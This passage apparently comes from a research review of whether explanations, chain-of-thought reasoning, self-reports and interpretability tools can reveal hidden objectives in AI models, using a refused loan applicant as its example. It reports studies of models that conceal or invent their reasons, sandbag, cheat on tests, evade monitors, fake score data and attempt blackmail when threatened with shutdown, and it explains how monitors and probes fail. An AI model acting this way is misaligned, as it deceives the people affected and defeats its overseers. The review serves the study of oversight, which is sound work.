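SHAP is a harder case because it uses an average over other people, so it also depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant. If that average covered everyone, the rare files with notes would affect it. But a bonus of 0.5 on one file in 10 million changes the average score by only 0.00000005, and if a program estimates the average from a hundred past applicants, that sample would almost certainly not include such a file. SHAP may still give different explanations for two models that behave identically near the applicant. The third step is therefore too strong as a general claim, but the conclusion requires only one model with a hidden objective and the same explanation.

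Some explanations make a claim about a whole region of possible applications. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual "strong" if it is the closest application that would have changed the decision. A strong counterfactual guarantees that every closer application would also have been refused, which rules out some models, however complex the bank's model is. In practice, programs search for a nearby application with a different result but cannot guarantee that it is the closest. Even a strong counterfactual would cover only applications near the refused one, but the bank would need a guarantee for every application it might receive.

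### Models simple enough to read

Whether two models can agree on the inputs examined and differ elsewhere depends on what kinds of model are possible. If everyone knew the bank used a straight-line formula, version B would have to contain a term of 0.5 × n, and the gradient would reveal it. Günther and colleagues prove that, for such formulas, the score and the gradient at a single point determine the whole model.

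Weaker results also hold for other restricted classes. An explanation is informative here if the models in F<sub>explain</sub> are, as a set, less able to fit random labels than those in F<sub>predict</sub>. Gradients are informative if the model's slope is limited and cannot change too quickly. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Adding even tiny wiggles to a straight line can make gradients uninformative, because the gradient at an applicant's data point may describe only the wiggle there.

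Even an informative explanation can exclude many models without excluding version B. Language models are also unlikely to meet the conditions in any useful form. In the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, changing one digit of the year in the prompt switched the model's behaviour.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build models that people can understand, because explaining opaque models was likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. The argument doesn't apply to such understandable models, because nobody has to infer how they work from a sample of their behaviour. Someone who reads the whole of version A can see that it has no rule about officers' notes.

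This is a good answer for a credit score based on a few numbers. It doesn't work for a large language model, because no one can read its weights as a set of rules. If the bank used a language model only to extract figures for a readable formula, the formula would have no hidden objective, but one might still affect the figures. A model with a hidden objective of pleasing officers could overstate the debts of applicants they disliked. The applicant could at least check those figures against her own records, but she couldn't check for a hidden preference for short letters that way.

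### The randomised-weights test

The argument so far holds even if every explanation is accurate. Many explanations are inaccurate, and some of the best-known evidence for this comes from image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, working from the output back to the input, which destroyed what the network had learned. At each stage they produced a new saliency map and compared it with the original. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change substantially.

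The plain gradient changed, and so did GradCAM, which uses activations from a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back through the network but discards the negative ones, hardly changed. It gave much the same picture for a trained network as for a random one, even though computing it requires the weights. So a method can use a model's internals without revealing what is in them.

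Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself. Someone judging by eye could have taken the map for a good explanation.

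In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The researchers also showed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

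Later work has narrowed these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave gradients unmodified do respond to randomised weights, including a version of SHAP for neural networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for the randomised one. It may therefore have failed in 2018 partly because of images with only one obvious thing to highlight.

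The test is still in use. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists it among methods for evaluating explanations, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2018 work as evidence of the gradient's limitations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new kind of image model. But passing it proves little, because a method that used the weights to generate a meaningless pattern would also pass, since new weights would produce a new pattern.

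### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only a feature attribution can tell how the model would respond if a feature changed. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method that meets two conditions. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output for a given person and its average output for a comparison group, called the baseline. Second, if the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the method must score each feature as it would if that feature were the model's only input.

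The possible models must also include ones that follow any pattern of interest near the applicant and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this. Finally, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

A model with income as its only input shows why attribution can fail. Suppose it scores the applicant 0.7 at an income of £30,000 and the average applicant 1.2 at £40,000. The attribution to income must then be 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. In one such model, the score might rise steadily between those incomes, so a £2,000 pay rise would bring her to 0.8. In another, it might fall to 0.6 at £32,000 before climbing to 1.2. The attribution is −0.5 in both, but the pay rise would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second.

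Suppose she uses the attribution to guess whether a small pay rise would help. Let sensitivity be her chance of being right when it would help, and specificity her chance of being right when it would not, each for the model on which she does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

She could do just as well without an explanation. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always guessing that a rise would help gives 1 and 0.

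This result is about the worst case, so attribution might still work well on models produced by ordinary training. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a similar local method sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because those networks had learned fairly simple rules. On images, every method was close to chance.

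Günther and colleagues have since extended this line of work from attribution to counterfactuals and Anchors. They also identified when explanations do carry information. Their results are theoretical and do not measure how much a person could learn from an explanation in practice.

The theorem strengthens an already strong case against using local explanations to rule out hidden objectives. It concerns the model's behaviour close to the applicant, where a local explanation should be most reliable. If SHAP can fail there, it gives no basis for confidence about how the model treats a rare file that looks nothing like hers.

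### What this means for the applicant

In defense of these explanations, nobody designed them to detect deception. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes for explanations: encouraging people to adopt a system, justifying individual decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving models, and helping people learn. Only the third comes close to the safety question, and it usually means finding an error in a particular case. If the bank's record of the applicant's debt is wrong, a counterfactual may help her find the mistake whether or not the model has a hidden objective.

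Günther and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that explanation methods have to examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, so it makes sense to ask what an explanation reveals about that behaviour. They conclude that, without further guarantees, nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations, and doubt that such explanations could be appropriate under the AI Act.

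That conclusion goes further than their proofs. Telling an applicant that an income of £36,000 would have been enough may give them exactly what they want to know, and the bank can check it by running the altered application. The explanation is uninformative in their technical sense because it fixes the decision at only one more point. But Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision, not enough information to reconstruct the model. Their objection is stronger when a regulator wants to use a few explanations to certify how the model treats everyone.

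Unfaithful explanations harm the applicant, however. In one example from Martens and colleagues, a lender cites employment stability although its model doesn't use it. An applicant who believed this might stay in a job she wanted to leave and be refused again for the same undisclosed reason. She also couldn't challenge that reason, because she wouldn't know about it. Martens and colleagues warn that such explanations can create an illusion of accountability.

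A faithful explanation can be useless. Günther and colleagues point out that a method could simply repeat the model's output. "We refused you because you scored 0.7" is faithful, but an applicant who already knows her score learns nothing from it. Providers can also manipulate explanations to make a model look harmless.

Explanations may also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model whose inputs include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely related. If a lender retrained the model 20 times with different random starting values, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The paper reports this kind of instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. It is a preprint and needs independent checking, partly because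 it misreports Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that the two conditions on attribution methods cannot hold together, when SHAP meets both. The instability does not necessarily make the explanations unfaithful, since the retrained models may really rely on different features, but the reason in the applicant's refusal letter could still depend on chance.

The applicant's problem is easier than the safety investigator's because her explanation has to be right about far fewer inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, at least nine times in ten, whether a model responds to any of ten features. This assumes that the model's output cannot change too abruptly, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. The bank can find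 out whether a £2,000 pay rise would help the applicant just by changing that one figure and running the application again, several times if the model's answers vary. No comparable list of queries would show whether the model has a hidden objective.

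## Can a model's own account of its reasons be trusted?

The bank could tell its language model to end every refusal with a sentence explaining the decision. Such an explanation is called a self-rationale. It would cost almost nothing, require neither white-box access nor a specialist, and read as if a competent loan officer had written it, so banks and applicants would both want one.

Self-rationales come in several forms. A model may answer a question about a decision it has already made. It may also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it decides. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length, but users often see only the final answer. Researchers have also trained models to describe their own states or predict their own behaviour.

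The argument against inferring honesty from post-hoc explanations also applies to self-rationales, because they are part of a model's behaviour. But self-rationales may have one advantage, because the model that writes them contains the mechanism they describe, and that mechanism might influence the text.

### Adding one way and describing another

In one well-studied case, a model's account of how it reached an answer did not match its internal computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used circuit tracing to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another determined that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

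According to the researchers, a model learns these two skills separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learns to add through whatever weight changes produce correct sums. The bank's model has presumably also learned from people how a refusal letter should sound.

Causal evidence supports part of this account. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. But the evidence covers only a few examples. The researchers got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

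### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought looks more promising because the model writes it before answering and can use it to reach the answer. To test whether it is complete, researchers add something to the prompt that is meant to influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples where the correct answer always came first. The models began to favour the first option. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the pattern never appeared in the models' written reasoning.

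Those models predate today's reasoning models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate that the reasoning is complete. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

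Young extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor and another to a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role.

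Models disclosed the hint in 70 per cent of cases overall, but the figure ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between models, and model size did not predict it well. Disclosure was lowest, at 36 per cent, when the hint claimed that the model had given the suggested answer before, and highest, at 79 per cent, for the stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure disclosure. A second classification method, which began with a keyword search, gave 83 per cent overall. For one model, the two methods gave 68 and 99 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test but 39 per cent in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since any change to a prompt can alter an uncertain answer. Young's paper is a single-author preprint, and its exact figures need confirmation. But neither study found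 a model that reliably disclosed what had influenced it.

An omission is harder to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a mention doesn't prove the hint mattered, because a model may bring it up only while checking an answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint biases the reasoning slightly, with the effect building up over many sentences. The written steps would then really lead to the answer, but the hint would have affected which steps the model wrote. At the bank, a long letter might make the model write more about an applicant's debts. "Your debts are too high" would be a real reason for the refusal, but it would leave out the letter's influence, which she would most want to challenge.

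Sometimes a model doesn't reach its answer by the steps it writes down. Lindsey and colleagues traced three pieces of mathematical reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which could pass for ordinary working. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and computed it. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. In the third, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning arrived at the new one.

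### What reaches the reader

The applicant would probably see even less than the chain of thought, because a bank would base its letter on the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words associated with that hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
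|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning omits the hint** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The 55.4 per cent figure does not mean that models concealed their reasons in more than half of cases, because the prompt asked them to select one option and many answers were a single letter with no reasons. The search terms also included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear by chance, especially in long reasoning.

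Invented reasons are more troubling than missing ones. In one case, the hint pointed to the claim that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. Its answer justified the hinted claim on the grounds that diabetic patients often produce more dilute urine with fewer minerals, an argument that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. Young found such cases by reading about 60 responses chosen from a few models and hints, so their overall frequency is unknown.

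An applicant who received a reason like this would have trouble telling that it wasn't the actual reason for the decision, because it would be specific and fluent and might describe her finances accurately.

### Why safety researchers still read the reasoning

Safety researchers can use a chain of thought even if it is incomplete, because they are interested in its monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines this as whether a monitor, which may be a person or another model, can use the reasoning to tell if a model is taking dangerous actions. The monitor can miss many of the influences on an answer and still be useful if it catches the dangerous plans.

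The case for monitoring is that a model can do only so much reasoning without writing. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a long task it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back later. If a harmful action needs that much reasoning, some of the plan should appear in the text. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing out any reasoning, so the hint experiments may understate how much a monitor would see on harder tasks.

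The bank's model could mark down long letters without mentioning length in its written reasoning. An AI agent at the bank would be more likely to need a written plan if it set out to alter a bank statement, update the records that would contradict it and avoid an audit, and a monitor could catch that plan. Monitoring is therefore better suited to elaborate misconduct than to the small, habitual bias that might have led the bank to refuse the applicant's loan.

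In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a joint paper on the subject. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, presented it as a "new and fragile opportunity". *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose it:

- Developers may penalise incriminating reasoning, and the model may learn to leave it out.
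- The reasoning may leak by accident into the material that developers grade during training.
- Future models may do more of their reasoning in activations, where there is no text to read.
- The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that rewards only polished answers may change the reasoning too.

The paper adds a fifth, badly specified training rewards.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the underlying assumption. The paper distinguishes four levels at which a model may need its written reasoning. Experiments on difficult prediction tasks tested the three lowest levels and found monitoring failures at all three. A model may need to write something to reach its answer, yet leave out what the monitor needs to know. This weakens the case for monitoring, although the experiments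 did not cover the highest level, where the case should be strongest.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a decline in monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. Gizmodo reported that the system card called the decrease "substantial". The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI judged Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. It said that preserving monitorability remained a core goal, but that developers also need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

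Outsiders currently depend on developers to report such changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring requires. Developers would choose how to measure each one, which would let them adopt better methods but could make companies' figures hard to compare.

### Models that report on themselves

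Some self-reports seem to draw on information that an outsider lacks. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. If the first model had no information beyond what its behaviour revealed, the second should have predicted that behaviour equally well. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the first model did better.

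*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models can sometimes state a rule they picked up in training, and that researchers can train this ability. But when Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about language with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences, they found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. A model's apparent self-knowledge may therefore only be knowledge of what similar models tend to do.

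Researchers can test self-reports more directly by changing the internal state that a model is supposed to report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations that a concept produced, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected "thought". In one trial, the injected pattern came from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

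Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models often add details that nobody can verify. The correct reports still show that an internal state can influence a model's description of it, but not that a model can explain why it made a decision, which is much more complicated than noticing a foreign pattern in its activations.

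Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three smaller open models a task that was easier to score. The researchers either injected a concept at one of ten places in a text or changed nothing, and each model had to name the place or answer "none". The models found the right place in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice of place. The researchers chose concepts that the models were relatively good at locating, so the figures would probably be lower for concepts in general.

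False alarms were also common. When nothing had changed, the models correctly answered "none" between 63 and 89 per cent of the time on average. In one version of the task, which shuffled the order of the digits labelling the places, Llama reported a change in 87 per cent of trials that had none.

Zou and colleagues also found how the reports arise. A small group of attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) affected whether a model reported any change. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which location it named. When the researchers reset the first group, the models tended to answer "none" even if the later heads still carried the location. A model can therefore have information about its own state and still fail to report it.

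*Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their own states do draw on those states, but that asking for a rating changes those states. The paper advises against using such a rating as a measurement unless someone has shown that it tracks the state before the question.

### The refused applicant's letter

A model's account of its reasons can reveal a problem much more easily than it can rule one out. If the bank's model wrote in its reasoning that loan officers dislike long letters, the bank would have good grounds to investigate. It could shorten the letter without changing the facts and rerun the application several times. Even an admission needs this kind of check, because models sometimes report things that did not happen. Zou and colleagues cite a finding by Hahami and colleagues that some apparent introspection in answer to yes-or-no questions was partly a general shift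 towards "yes". An unprompted remark is therefore better evidence than agreement with a leading question.

A model's failure to mention an improper factor is stronger evidence that there was none if the model usually discloses such factors. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an improper factor influenced the refusal, and that the model never mentions such a factor when it played no part. If the model discloses real influences 25 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, not mentioning one lowers the chance to 7.7 per cent. At a disclosure rate of 2 per cent, the chance falls only to 9.8 per cent. At 90 per cent, the best rate in Young's test, it falls to about 1 per cent. But nobody has shown that a rate measured with planted hints also holds for a bias that the model learned in training.

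Developers can even deliberately train a model to conceal its motives. Lindsey and colleagues describe an experimental model that kept its motive secret when asked, because its developers had penalised it for mentioning that motive.

Suppose the model wrote this sentence in the applicant's letter: "Your debts are too high relative to your income." She can use it to check the debt and income on file, but neither she nor the bank should treat it as an established account of why the bank refused her. EU law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her data, and a bank that copies the sentence without testing it doesn't know whether it has given that explanation.

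The bank can test the reason it gave by lowering her debts in the file and running the application again. If the model still recommends refusal when the file shows no debts, debt alone did not decide the matter, and the bank's letter is at best incomplete. If the recommendation changes, her debts mattered, but the length of the letter she sent may have mattered too. She could ask the bank whether it ran this test, and whether it kept the model's reasoning as well as the answer it used to write its letter.

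## How well do methods that read internals find hidden objectives?

Asking a model about its objectives fails if the model has learned to conceal them. Safety researchers hope to find concealed objectives by reading the model's internals, and since 2025 they have tested whether this works by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking others to find it.

### A game with a planted objective

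In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised an "auditing game". One group trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned that reward models give higher scores to answers with certain features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it tried to include those features. When asked for a banana bread recipe, for example, it tended to add chocolate. The group also trained it not to reveal this objective, which resembles the bank model's imagined objective of pleasing loan officers.

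Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of its training data. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. But Shah and colleagues note that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed. The exercise is good evidence that people can uncover a concealed objective, but much weaker evidence about how much reading the internals contributed. A bank that licenses its model from a developer would probably have no training data to search.

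*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game in which auditors tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access was not enough for the auditors to identify them. The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. The researchers later tried the method on two of the models, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, but remained largely divided over whether it would have helped.

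### AuditBench

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to examine. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

The researchers made the 56 models by training each behaviour into a model in four ways. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to. Some learned only to imitate evasive answers, while others were also penalised for confessing.

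The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. The most successful raised the rate to 58 per cent. It used a second language model to write varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Having the model under investigation write the user's next message gave 53.2 per cent, and forcing it to begin its answer with chosen words gave 51.6 per cent.

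The effect of white-box tools depended on how the model had been trained:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | By imitating evasive answers | A rise from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From documents describing it | With confessions penalised as well | A fall of 3.5 percentage points |
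| From demonstrations | By imitating evasive answers | Almost none |
| From demonstrations | With confessions penalised as well | A fall of 3.8 percentage points |

A tool can lower the success rate by wasting the investigator's time. The worst tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often produced false admissions of faults, which the investigator then pursued.

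White-box tools sometimes helped the investigator a lot. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder turned up features related to AI governance. Two of the black-box tools did better, with the behaviour found in 15 of 16 runs.

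In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues say that more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence. Their results therefore partly reflect the abilities of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and nearly all come from copies of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

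The scoring also makes the success rates higher than they would be in practice. A developer with ten guesses about a real model would still have to work out which, if any, was correct. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark does not measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### Deception probes and false alarms

Probes need so little compute that a developer could run them on every conversation to monitor a model after release. In 2024, researchers used probes to detect when models with a planted trigger were about to misbehave, and several groups have since worked on detecting deception more generally.

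*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much a probe's usefulness depends on the number of false alarms a developer will accept. The researchers tested a probe for falsification on records of Google's Gemini working as an agent. Its AUROC was 0.979, which means roughly that it would rank a random case of falsification above a random honest one 98 times in 100. When they set the threshold so that 2 per cent of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification, but when they lowered the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent.

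The researchers replayed Gemini's records through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations, not Gemini's. Such a probe can help an auditor sort through transcripts, but it could not detect an intention that left no trace in what Gemini wrote or did.

A much better probe would still produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose one catches 95 per cent of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, and that 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. A million conversations would then include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe would flag 95. It would also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,900, or 9,999. The chance that an alarm is correct is

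95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

or slightly less than 1 per cent. At five minutes each, checking the alarms would take about 840 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the rate of false alarms would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

The developer could not tell from the number of alarms that something was wrong. If every conversation were honest, the probe would raise about 10,000 alarms per million conversations. The deceptive conversations add only 94, which is less than the 100 or so by which the total would typically vary by chance.

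The difficulty arises because positive cases are rare. If a test of whole models had the same error rates, and a developer initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its model had a hidden objective, an alarm would raise that probability to 91 per cent.

A second check on the flagged conversations would help if it made different mistakes from the first probe. With the same error rates and independent errors, it would leave about 90 deceptive conversations and 100 honest ones flagged. Another probe on the same activations would probably repeat many of the first probe's errors, but a person reading the transcript might not.

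### Who decides what counts as deception?

To measure a probe's error rates, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

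In one example, Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of the model made each decision from the summary. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor.

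It may have done so to fool the monitor, or it may merely have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues suspect a reflex, because the training task was so narrow. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation, for instance by convincing it that nobody was monitoring the summaries, and see whether its behaviour changes. The distinction matters for testing a detector, since a detector of strategic deception could work correctly without flagging a reflex. It matters less to the applicant, who has the same grounds for complaint either way.

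Role play makes deception harder to label. Several studies of deception detectors use a scenario in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, trades on inside information and may then lie to its boss about it. If it lies, it may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be following what it takes to be instructions for a story. In a similar scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who assures the president that no documents are missing. It described its posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might.

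A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise. When it falsely claimed to be Qwen, it may have been mistaken rather than lying.

Researchers could instead label a conversation as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Such statements are usually clear, but this method labels a deceptive conversation as honest if the model doesn't write down its intention. A probe trained on these labels might learn only to recognise words about deceiving people. It would then miss a model that deceives without writing them, and catching such a model is the main reason for reading internals.

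### What internals have revealed about released models

Anthropic has also studied the internals of models it released, often to find out whether they recognise when they are being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, and Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Mythos Preview.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports measurements of suspicion that the model did not express. Internals suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The analysis found unspoken suspicion in 6.5 per cent of turns and suspicion that the model also voiced in 0.3 per cent, so someone who read only the model's words would have missed nearly all of it.

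In another 0.8 per cent of turns in the same breakdown, the model voiced suspicion but its internals showed no clear sign of it. If the categories mean what they appear to, the internal method missed about three-quarters of the suspicion that the model voiced, and presumably some of the unspoken suspicion too.

The most striking result so far comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. For the activations h at one layer, it computes

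lens(h) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> norm(Jh))

The researchers used a thousand prompts to estimate J, the average effect of a small change in h on the network's final layer. The model's output matrix, W<sub>U</sub>, turns the result into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging is meant to separate concepts that are generally ready to appear in the model's output from quirks of a single prompt.

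The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario in which an executive plans to shut the model down and the model learns that he is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. By the calculation used earlier for 10,000 clean tests, this would put the rate of blackmail on such prompts below 1.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the lens's output for the early part of the prompt included words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent.

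This is a clear case of internals revealing a tendency that behaviour had concealed, although the model still refused in most runs. Before the change, the model wrote in 71 per cent of runs that the scenario was a test, so a person reading its reasoning would already have had good cause to distrust the result. They would still have needed to remove that suspicion, through the internals or some other way, to find out what the model would do without it.

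Other findings add less to what the transcript shows. In a test before Claude Opus 4.6's release, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance, and it edited the file of scores instead. As the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents this as catching the model fabricating data, but the transcript already showed the edit. The lens added evidence that the model represented the edit as dishonest, which helps distinguish misconduct from a mistake.

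Gurnee and colleagues also returned to the model from the 2025 auditing game. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the lens, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version without the planted objective. Chalmers had suggested that a goal stored in the weights might leave no trace in the activations during unrelated work, but this model's goal did. However, the researchers already knew the objective and could check for the right words. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen the two words in a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

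### Doubts about the programme

Some of the strongest doubts about these methods have come from researchers who work on them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers said they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. In one test, the autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

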